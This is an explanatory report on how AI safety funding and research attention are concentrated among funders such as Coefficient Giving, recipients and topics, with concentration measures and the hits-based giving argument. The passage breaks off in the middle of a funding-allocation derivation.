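# Concentration of funding and attention in AI safety, and whether the quality of proposals justifies it

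## How AI safety work is funded, and what "too concentrated" would mean

AI safety is work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some technical researchers study alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes as developing AI systems "that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Others study what goes on inside a trained model (interpretability) or test models for dangerous abilities. The rest of the work is writing policy, training newcomers and reporting on AI companies. Most AI safety work earns little or no revenue, so it depends on funders, who have to choose what to support.

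### Who pays

Philanthropy is the largest source of funding for AI safety work. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is "the biggest funder in the space by far", according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy mostly direct other people's money, designing giving strategies for wealthy clients and recommending grants. Pooled funds are another source, such as the Astralis Foundation, which collects from more than a dozen donors.

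Governments and AI companies also fund safety work, sometimes jointly. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with backing from several governments, companies and philanthropies. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. AI companies also employ safety researchers, but lists of grants don't include that spending.

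These categories overlap, so it is hard to define "one funder". Coefficient Giving distributes the money of one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, but also advises other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million in 2025, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Moskovitz also joined Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Counting funders by who makes the decisions will therefore give a different answer from counting them by whose money it is. A dollar can also be counted twice, once when Coefficient gives it to an organisation that makes grants and again when that organisation passes it on.

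### How a grant comes about

At Coefficient Giving, a grant usually starts with a programme officer, who knows one area and looks for people to fund in it. Its *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages. First, the investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator asks about the plan, the likely obstacles and what the group would do with grants of different sizes. This second stage typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Senior staff then decide whether to make the grant, based on a fuller write-up. Approved grants go through a legal check and are paid, and Coefficient Giving checks in periodically until the grant ends or comes up for renewal.

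More than 99.5% of the grants that pass the internal decision are paid, so nearly all the selection has happened by then. Much of it happens at the start, when staff think of some candidates and not others. A group that nobody thinks of won't appear in any record of rejected proposals. The process has also become quicker. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, set up an institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation.

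In an open call, applicants come to the funder, so the unsuccessful ones can at least be counted. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes to complete, and it replies in five days on average. When grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33. Manifund reports both cases.

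Public bodies tend to involve more people in deciding which applications to fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a call for research on protecting infrastructure and institutions from AI-related risks, which drew over 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the 82 on merit and potential impact, and the Institute chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses several evaluators, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that they estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and software then calculates the amounts.

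At the other extreme is regranting, in which a platform gives chosen individuals a budget and each makes grants on their own judgement. Manifund (2025) offered its regrantors, most of them working researchers, $100,000 or more each to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund can veto a grant but defers strongly to the regrantor, and it publishes who gave what to whom and why.

A well-known name can influence all of these procedures, though at different points. It affects who gets to talk to a programme officer or regrantor, and panel reviewers see it on the application while they score.

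### Three kinds of concentration

Complaints that AI safety is "too concentrated" conflate three things. Funder concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its few largest funders. Recipient concentration is the share of that money that goes to its few largest recipients. Idea concentration is the share of the field's attention (discussion, citations, researchers' working hours) that goes to its few most prominent ideas. Idea concentration is the hardest to measure because nobody keeps accounts of attention.

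Funders, recipients and ideas can each be concentrated without the others being so. BlueDot Impact has one big funder and many small recipients. A single grant from Coefficient Giving supplied $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot had raised, and by November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, about $7,200 each on average. The research group FAR.AI is nearly the reverse, a large recipient with several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that the group received over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from backers that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even thirty groups with thirty different funders could all be pursuing the same idea.

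Two simple measures work for any of the three. Take an invented field with five projects and $10 million:

| Project | Money | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7.0m | 0.70 | 0.4900 |
| B | $1.0m | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| C | $1.0m | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| D | $0.5m | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| E | $0.5m | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The top share is the fraction held by the largest party or parties, here 70% for the largest one and 80% for the largest two. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.515. It equals 1 when one party holds everything and 0.2 when five parties hold equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same index, here about 1.9, so the field is about as concentrated as one split equally between two parties.

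The top share doesn't reflect how the rest is divided. If B had all of the remaining 30%, A's share would still be 70%, but the index would rise to 0.58. The index, however, depends on what counts as one party. If A were seven independent teams in one organization, with $1 million each, counting them separately would lower the index from 0.515 to 0.095 without any change in funding.

### Quality before and after the fact

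Proposal quality is the good per dollar that a well-informed judge would expect from a proposal, using only what anyone could know on the day of the decision. "Expect" here refers to expected value, which is the sum of the good in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose two proposals cost the same. One has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does none, so its expected value is 10 units. The other is certain to do 5 units. The first proposal is twice as good, but there is a 90% chance that it will do no good and look like the worse choice in hindsight.

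Grantmakers try to judge grants before making them. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) lists, among other things to examine, a group's leadership, the grant's cost-effectiveness and predictions of how the grant will turn out. Written predictions are especially useful because they record what the grantmaker believed before anyone knew the result.

But funders often defend their choices in public by pointing to results. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) most prominently features the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to Timaeus, a new research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Manifund estimates that, as an investment, the early grant would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that the whole regranting programme had cost.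 Manifund reasons that giving is "hits-based", so a few successes can make up for everything else.

That may be right about the total, but it is weak evidence that Timaeus was visibly the better proposal in 2023, partly because Manifund chose the example afterwards from a long list of grants. Success is also measured by later funding rather than research findings, so if well-known groups receive large grants whatever their merit, those grants will still count as success.

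The quality of a proposal may differ from the quality of the work that follows. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, who writes as an insider of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says it is very hard to predict how good a participant's work will be. According to the commenter, even after reviewing research plans, the programme's selectors were repeatedly surprised by participants who did better or worse than expected. This is one person's impression, but that person has many cases to compare.

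### Fame

Fame is how widely people know of a person, group or idea, excluding anything a judge can infer about quality from that. The exclusion matters because a good reputation is usually some evidence of quality. A group that has finished four hard projects is more likely to finish a fifth, and a three-page proposal may not show that. Toner wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an early account of how Open Philanthropy worked, that if the person or organisation was strong enough, the staff did not want to worry too much about whether the idea itself looked strong to them. This policy is defensible where plans change every few months but competence is stable.

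But reputations also grow for reasons that have little to do with competence. People may be well known because they write for a large audience, arrived early, live in the same city as the funders, or already have money. Suppose a judge who has read a proposal closely and knows the applicant's past work in detail then learns that the applicant is famous. If this should not change the judge's estimate of quality, any extra money the applicant receives as a result is for fame.

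Reputation can also mislead more subtly, through double counting. If four funders back a group but three of them relied on the first one's judgement, a fifth funder who counts four favourable judgements is overconfident, because there was only one. Nothing in FAR.AI's announcement suggests that its backers copied one another, but outsiders can't tell an independent judgement from a borrowed one. Sociologists use the term "cumulative advantage" for early success that keeps attracting further success, whatever caused it.

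In practice, no one judging a proposal has the complete record, so the applicant's name nearly always affects the judgment partly through the information it provides and partly through fame. People disagree about how much each contributes.

### When concentration is too much

Suppose two fields, Peak and Plain, both divide their money as in the table. In Peak, project A would do far more good with a given sum than any of the others, while in Plain all five projects are equally good. In both fields, A gets 70% of the money and the Herfindahl index is 0.515. You can't tell the two fields apart from their grant lists, so uneven funding alone doesn't prove that money is too concentrated.

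The benchmark has to be warranted concentration, which is how uneven funding would be if funders considered only proposal quality and diminishing returns (each further dollar does less good as a project receives more). Funding is too concentrated if it is more uneven than that.

How much concentration quality justifies depends on how returns change with funding. Suppose a project of quality *q* that receives *x* dollars does *q*√*x* of good, so that four times the money does twice the good. The best division makes the last dollar equally useful in every project, which here means giving money in proportion to *q*². A should then get seven times as much as B if it is about 2.6 times as good, and fourteen times as much as D if it is about 3.7 times as good. If those are the true ratios in Peak, its index of 0.515 is exactly what quality justifies. In Plain, quality justifies an index of 0.2,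 and any concentration above that is excess.

If returns fall more slowly, small differences in quality justify large differences in funding. Suppose the good done grows with *x* to the power 0.9, so that doubling the money brings 87% more good. A then needs to be only about 1.2 times as good as B to warrant seven times the funding. Two people who agree on how good every project is can therefore still disagree about whether the field is too concentrated, because they disagree about how much good the leading group would do with its next million.

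Dividing money too evenly can lose as much good as concentrating it too much, so an even split is no safer as a default than a lopsided one. Under the square-root rule, Plain loses about 14% of the good it could have done because it gives A so much. Peak would lose the same share if it divided its money equally.

According to another comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, researchers who would all fit the description "exceptional" differ in impact by a factor of at least ten thousand. Even if this guess is right, it does not follow that funding should be nearly so uneven. How concentrated funding should be depends on the differences a judge could have seen in advance, which may be much smaller than the differences in actual impact.

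Funding can also be too concentrated without anyone having judged proposals badly or been swayed by a well-known name. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and that it expects to keep turning down even good proposals to prioritise its most important bets. A funder with too few investigators may sensibly make a few large grants when, with unlimited staff, it would have made many small ones. The money would then be more concentrated than the quality of proposals warrants, and the remedy would be more grantmakers.

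There are three main positions on whether AI safety funding is too concentrated. The first is that funding is concentrated because the leading groups and ideas are much better than the rest, and informed funders can tell. The second is that well-known people and ideas get more money and attention than they merit, because people give reputation more weight than it deserves as evidence of quality. The third is that funders should spread their money more widely even if the leading groups are the best, because each extra dollar given to the same group achieves less, funders make mistakes in judging quality, and a field that depends on a few funders and ideas has little to fall back on when one fails.

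## How unevenly money and attention are spread

All three positions share the premise that a few funders and groups account for most of the money. The available figures support this, but many are plans or estimates. There are fewer measures of attention, and the best ones count conference papers, which are only part of the field's output.

### Funders

Manifund keeps a running table of what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The amounts below come from its version of 1 November 2026, and the last column shows each 2026 amount as a share of the total.

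| Funder | Whose money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409m | $1,000m | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly its clients | $60m | $200m | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | $100m | 5.4% |
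| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45m | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15m | $40m | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | about $0 | $11m | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | no figure | $10m | 0.5% |
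| Manifund | Donors on its platform | $6m | $8m | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | Donations | $1.2m | $4m | 0.2% |
| **Total** | | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The Herfindahl index falls from 0.54 to 0.33, equivalent to going from slightly fewer than two equal funders to three. Coefficient expects to give almost two and a half times as much in 2026 as in 2025, but its share falls because the other funders together expect to increase their giving faster, from $157 million to $852 million. Coefficient's squared share still makes up 0.29 of the 0.33.

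Much of that fall in concentration depends on spending that is still unconfirmed. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats and young people's use of AI as well as the safety of models. By November it had not published a list of those grants. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share of 2026 giving would be 62% and the index 0.42. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's figure is a maximum ("up to $100m") for all its causes, including animal welfare.

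Funding plans can also turn out too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but ended up recommending $63.13 million. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors share evaluators and coordinate their grants, anticipated about $20 million for its first round when it launched (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*), and now expects $45 million. But these funders are small, so doubling one's budget barely changes the index.

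Coefficient's own figure matters far more, and it could be too high or too low. The $409 million for 2025 combines $324.3 million in grants from its fund for navigating transformative AI with $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Leaving out the second fund lowers Coefficient's share to 67% and the index to 0.48. But the public lists omit some AI grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building alone, which is more than the AI fund's listed total. The lists also change after the fact. The 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell by $12 million within two weeks this autumn, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

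The uncertainty is larger for 2026. The $1 billion that Coefficient plans to allocate is for catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Its two public lists showed $286.9 million in grants for the year so far, and three large grants that it has announced but not listed add about $240 million. Together, these grants account for just over half of the $1 billion, with two months of the year left.

The table leaves out some funding. For example, the Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, and including them would lower Coefficient's share for that year by less than one percentage point. Safety research inside AI companies may be a much bigger omission. Every $100 million of it would lower Coefficient's 2026 share by almost three percentage points. This spending belongs in a measure of all safety research, but not in a measure of the funding that outside groups can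 apply for.

Other money appears twice, such as Coefficient's funding of BlueDot and the roughly $2 million that the Long-Term Future Fund put into Lightcone Commons before it closed. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invites proposals for about $10 million that Astralis is allocating with Macroscopic, so the same grants could count towards both funders' totals. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the big picture, and the BlueDot case supports this, since removing BlueDot from the table would raise Coefficient's share by only 0.3 percentage points.

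### Donors and judges

Counting donors instead of funds changes the measured concentration, because Moskovitz gives through more than one fund. Of the $63.13 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million and Tallinn $34.10 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's money were his and Tuna's, adding these sums would bring the couple's share to 56% of the 2026 total and the index to about 0.35.

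However, roughly a fifth of what Coefficient directed in 2025, across all its causes, came from donors other than the couple. If the same were true of its AI safety money in 2026, the couple's share would be about 45%, compared with 54% for Coefficient. Nobody has published that split for AI safety, so it isn't clear whether counting by donor makes the field look more concentrated overall. Counting by donor does show that some of the alternatives to Coefficient are less separate than they look. A group that Coefficient turned down in 2025 could apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where all the money was Tallinn's that year, but almost half of it was Moskovitz's in 2026.

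The Herfindahl index also doesn't account for donors whose fortunes rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, but gives no figures. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth certainly does, because it owns part of OpenAI. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore reduce the amounts in several rows of the table at once.

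It also matters who makes the judgements. Moskovitz's money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund follows the advice of the fund's evaluators, called recommenders, rather than Coefficient's staff. The twelve recommenders in 2025 were divided into a main group of six and two groups of three, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. According to the fund, Tallinn also specified how much he valued deferring to each recommender. The freedom group accounted for $13.99 million of the recommendations, nearly as much as the main group's $14.97 million, while the fairness group accounted for $1.8 million. For 2026 the fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million for the freedom group, but the group's total was $31.22 million, about half the round.

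No index of funders reflects that a single row in the table can contain several independent judges, or that the same judge can appear in more than one row. In addition to its recommenders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 "speculators", each of whom can approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares were recommenders for the fund in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

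### Recipients

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes every recommendation with its amount, which makes it the easiest place to measure how concentrated funding is among recipients. Its 2025 list has 88 entries worth $34.33 million. The ten largest total $12.96 million, or 38%, compared with 11% if the money had been split equally.

The largest recommendation was $2.035 million, or 6% of the round, for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, followed with about $1.6 million each. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is 0.023 for the whole list, about the same as if 43 recipients had received equal amounts. Half of the recommendations were for less than about $240,000.

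The list separates the Center for AI Safety from its political arm, and SecureBio from a project whose money SecureBio receives. Merging these pairs raises the top-ten share to 41%. The total also includes $9.7 million in pledges to match other people's donations, so groups may have received different amounts from those the fund recommended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, could claim $1.39 million of its $1.61 million only by raising money elsewhere.

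Regranting, in which many individuals each spend a small budget, does not spread money more evenly by the same measure. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants to about 90 projects between April 2025 and June 2026, which is close to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's number of recipients. The ten best-funded projects received about 60% of the $2 million total. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors, or 18% of the total. One of them, Neel Nanda, gave more than half of that and wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply.

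The high share is partly due to how small the other grants were. Regrantors paid for things like a $500 trip to a conference, and a list with dozens of tiny grants will look top-heavy even if no recipient gets much money. Forethought's $365,000 would have been an unremarkable grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. Still, Lightcone Infrastructure, Forethought, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and the training programme PIBBSS received support from both the regrantors and the fund.

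At Coefficient the grants are much larger. The averages below come from dividing each funder's total by its number of grants.

| Funder and period | Total | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $409.3m | 232 | $1.76m |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 so far (public lists) | $286.9m | 88 | $3.26m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33m | 88 | $390,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | $63.13m | 115 | $549,000 |
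| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10m | 27 | $370,000 |
| BlueDot career transition grants | $5.65m | 95 | $59,000 |
| Manifund regranting, April 2025 to June 2026 | $2.0m | 146 | $14,000 |
| BlueDot rapid grants | $3.50m | 1,181 | $3,000 |

Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about four and a half times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. BlueDot's average of about $7,000 combines two quite different programmes, one that pays people to change careers and another that mostly covers small expenses. Coefficient's average for 2026 may fall because it adds smaller grants to its lists late, but it could also rise, since including the three large announced grants would bring it to almost $6 million.

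The largest of the three is the $160 million for Resolution. That is slightly more than all the other funders in Manifund's table combined gave in 2025, and about three-quarters of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised since it began in 2019. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Jacob Tsimerman's institute is getting $10 million. Resolution and Redwood together are getting at least $230 million, which is 12% of what all thirteen funders expect to give in 2026, though some of the $230 million will arrive after 2026.

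These omissions make it hard to calculate a useful top-ten share for Coefficient. The grants missing from its public lists for 2026 are worth nearly as much as all the listed grants and include the biggest, so the lists alone would make its giving look more evenly spread than it is.

Two funders that could change the overall picture have published too little to measure. As of 1 November, Lightcone Commons had released no list of grantees or results, although one recipient, the prediction site Manifold Markets, had said it was getting $275,000. The OpenAI Foundation has published some grant lists, but not one for its AI resilience programme, which is the relevant one here. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, outside that programme, to explore how AI can help with things like local journalism and community services.

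AI safety funding is less concentrated than grant lists suggest when measured by who finally spends the money, because training programmes and other intermediaries pass some of it on. BlueDot, for example, is one large recipient on Coefficient's list, but some of its money may end up with hundreds of people. The field still depends just as much on the funder at the top, and a few people also decide whom each intermediary supports.

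### Research topics

The share of researchers' effort that goes to each idea is harder to measure, but published papers give a rough indication. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Silva mainly wanted to find out whether safety research addresses racism against Black people, and found that it almost never does. The sorting also produced a count of safety papers by topic.

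Of the 2,182 papers, 761 (35%) were about interpretability. Another 422 (19%) were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find ways of making it misbehave, and 398 (18%) were about alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour directly. These three topics, out of nineteen, account for 72% of the papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to), although all four subjects feature prominently in warnings about AI.

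Treating each topic as one party gives a Herfindahl index of 0.20, the same as about five topics of equal size would give. The index for funders is much higher, but the comparison doesn't mean much because interpretability alone covers several quite different lines of research.

The low counts at the bottom are also easy to misread, because Silva's corpus includes only peer-reviewed main-track papers. It leaves out blog posts, company reports and unreviewed papers, though Silva describes AI safety as a community that developed mainly outside universities. Control, for example, has just two papers in the corpus, yet Redwood Research, whose best-known work is on control, is receiving one of the largest grants in the field. Conference papers and funding therefore give opposite impressions of how much attention control gets.

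The topic labels are uncertain too. Silva had a second model repeat the sorting on a sample. The two sets of labels matched 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a central concern of a paper, but most papers met that criterion, so much of the agreement could be due to chance. Labeling errors might move a mid-sized topic's share by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to reverse a gap of 761 papers to two.

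The field has also grown too fast for a six-year total to describe it today. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so well over half of the corpus comes from 2025. Over that period, the emphasis shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. It compared authors by how many of the papers' keywords came from each field, and found that 83% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Only 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of same-side collaborations to 91%.

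This is evidence that the two fields are separate, not that a few ideas dominate one of them. It bears on the concentration of ideas mainly because so few people are in a position to carry ideas between the fields. Only 22% of the 20,690 authors had written more than one of the papers. Many of the others were presumably students, or researchers from other areas who happened to write one relevant paper, so counting everyone who has published on safety would greatly overstate how many people work on it.

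### How many people work on aligning superintelligence

In 2026, researchers argued online over a claim that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the claim is true, most of the field's attention goes to problems other than the one many of its funders care about most. The claim depends on a strict definition, which includes research intended to work however capable the system becomes, such as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, and excludes most efforts to make current models behave well.

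One critic estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. This critic agreed that incremental improvements have drawn much more investment than methods that could scale indefinitely, and that effective altruists, policymakers and machine learning researchers all underrate such methods. But the critic expected much of the incremental work to stay useful as models improve, including work on supervising models and on how they generalise from their training. On this view, the people doing it are working on alignment.

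Others objected that the strict definition wasn't applied consistently. It seemed to include Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can tell which is right, although debate doesn't scale indefinitely either. It also included an ambitious theoretical form of interpretability but excluded researchers building on existing interpretability methods. Defenders of the claim answered that making a current product more honest, for example by rewording its instructions, is worthwhile but has little to do with controlling a superintelligence.

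There was also some confusion about what "aligned" means. Some people take it to mean that a system shares human values, while others require only that it reliably follow its specification, whatever it would prefer to do. More people work on the second problem than on the first.

The estimate of a few hundred is one person's guess. Silva's paper counts at least show how much depends on the definition. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, has 37 papers, or 1.7% of the total. Adding scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors, brings the share to 7%. Adding alignment training and interpretability as well brings it to 60%. A careful headcount would also depend on the definition, because the two sides disagree mostly about whether today's methods will still work on much more capable systems, and counting the people who use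 those methods can't answer that.

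## The case that concentration follows quality

Few people defend concentrated funding as such, but grantmakers have written a good deal about how they choose what to fund. Their reasoning leads to concentration if three premises are true: projects differ enormously in how much good they do, people who know the field can see much of that difference before funding them, and the best groups can make good use of far more money than a typical group gets.

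### Betting on hits

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued for the first two premises in a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*. He suspected that giving is a "hits business" like venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky conceded that famous successes may be a biased sample, but he thought the bias was limited because these donors would already have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues.

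To find hits, he wanted funders to rely on deep knowledge of a field and involve as few decision-makers as possible. A large group with different views tends to settle on grants that everyone can defend, and he doubted these would include the extraordinary ones. He thought funders should then back strong leaders with few or no conditions, "rather than supporting unremarkable people/organizations to carry out plans that appeal to us".

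Karnofsky accepted that this would sometimes mean funding friends. He shared a house with people who cared about the same causes, and he wrote that barring friends from advising him or seeking grants would shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If a handful of projects do most of the good, missing one does more harm than making a somewhat biased decision. As safeguards, he proposed disclosing personal ties to decision-makers and asking staff without such ties for their views. Even so, outsiders will struggle to check whether the approach is working, because a funder with real insight and a funder that favours its friends would both back people whom few others rate, and neither could fully explain its choices.

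Hits-based giving is also an argument for taking risks rather than for concentrating funding. Karnofsky called hits "rare and probably hard to predict". A funder with no idea which of a hundred projects would be the hit should fund them all equally. Concentration makes sense only if the funder can identify some of the likelier hits, either at the start or once the work is under way.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the essay, states this more confidently. It describes "past performance predicts future results" as one of the funder's most consistent findings, though it gives no figures. It also says Coefficient sometimes offers promising grantees more than they asked for. Its list of bets that have not succeeded so far includes gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved any lives.

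### How much people differ

The best evidence for the first premise comes from outside AI safety. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd reviewed research on how unequal people's output is in many kinds of work. They compared fields by the top 1%'s share of total output. Some of these figures come from curves fitted to the data.

| Output | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|
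| Founders' equity in companies backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor | over 80% |
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Work done in jobs such as cook | 3.7% |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total. Scientific papers count as heavy-tailed and cooks' output doesn't, yet their rows in the table are almost the same, while startups are far more concentrated than either. Calling AI safety work heavy-tailed therefore isn't enough. Someone would have to show that it resembles startups more than physics papers, and nobody has measured that.

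Large differences in performance are plausible in complicated work, because small advantages compound if success depends on several abilities that multiply one another. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes eight abilities, from finding a good problem to persisting with revisions. Someone 25% better than average at each would be about six times as productive as average if the abilities multiply (1.25 to the power 8), but only 25% more productive if they add. Psychologists disagree about which model fits ordinary jobs, and a recent meta-analysis that Daniel and Todd cite favours the additive one.

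Differences may also be larger among people who have already passed a demanding selection process. Among scientists with above-average citations for papers in *Nature*, the top 1% received 26% of the citations. Daniel and Todd don't know how general this pattern is, but if it holds for AI safety, the groups that meet a funder's standard could still differ greatly.

### What a funder could have foreseen

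All of these figures describe results. A lottery also produces very unequal results, even though every ticket has the same chance, and winning is no reason to give someone more money for tickets. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the review, Todd acknowledged that past differences matter little for decisions if luck produced them.

Finding something that predicts success doesn't fully answer this objection. Daniel and Todd give an example in which performance equals intelligence multiplied by luck, where intelligence follows a bell curve and luck is heavy-tailed. Performance is then heavy-tailed, and intelligence predicts it. But forecasts based only on intelligence will follow a bell curve, because the extreme results come from luck, which nobody can see in advance.

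Researchers have best separated ability from luck in science. Sinatra and colleagues, in a 2016 paper in *Science* that Daniel and Todd analyse, studied 2,887 physicists with long careers. In their model, the citations to a paper equal the author's ability, which stays constant, times a random draw of luck. Ability at the 99th percentile of physicists was 2.9 times the median, while luck at the 99th percentile of papers was 9.4 times the median. Over a career of many papers, luck mostly averages out, so ability explains most of the difference between whole careers. A grant to a new group is probably more like a single paper than a whole career.

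The model also infers ability from citations, so if well-known physicists collect more citations for equally good papers, it will count some of their fame as ability. Estimating ability takes a long record, which many applicants for AI safety grants don't have. Even forecasts based on a physicist's first 20 papers were off by more than two standard deviations on a standard citation measure for about 40% of the most productive scientists.

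Other evidence suggests that people can partly predict research success much earlier. Among participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils scored out of 42, each extra point is associated with 4.5% more citations. At that rate, a 20-point difference would correspond to about 2.4 times as many citations.

Daniel and Todd still guess that foreseeable differences are heavy-tailed in complex work such as research or running an organisation. They call this debatable and say it rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed, which made them slightly less confident. They also argue that someone who is unsure should act as if differences were somewhat heavy-tailed, because averaging a heavy-tailed forecast with a thin-tailed one keeps some of the heavy tail. This is sensible, but it supports only moderate concentration.

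### How much money a better project should get

The case for concentration can hold even if foreseeable differences in quality are modest, because the best division of money gives projects funding that differs by a larger ratio than their quality does. Suppose that a project of quality *q* turns *x* dollars into *q*·*x*^*a* units of good, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The higher *a* is, the more slowly returns diminish. Doubling a project's money produces 15% more good if *a* is 0.2, 41% more if it is 0.5, and 74% more if it is 0.8.

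One more dollar to a project adds *a*·*q*·*x*^(*a*−1) units of good. As in the earlier example, the best division makes this amount the same for every project, since otherwise moving a dollar would do more good. Call that common value *m*. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*a*·*q*/*m*)^(1/(1−*a*)).

Since *a* and *m* are the same for all projects, each should get money in proportion to *q*^(1/(1−*a*)). The square-root rule used earlier is the case where *a* is 0.5.

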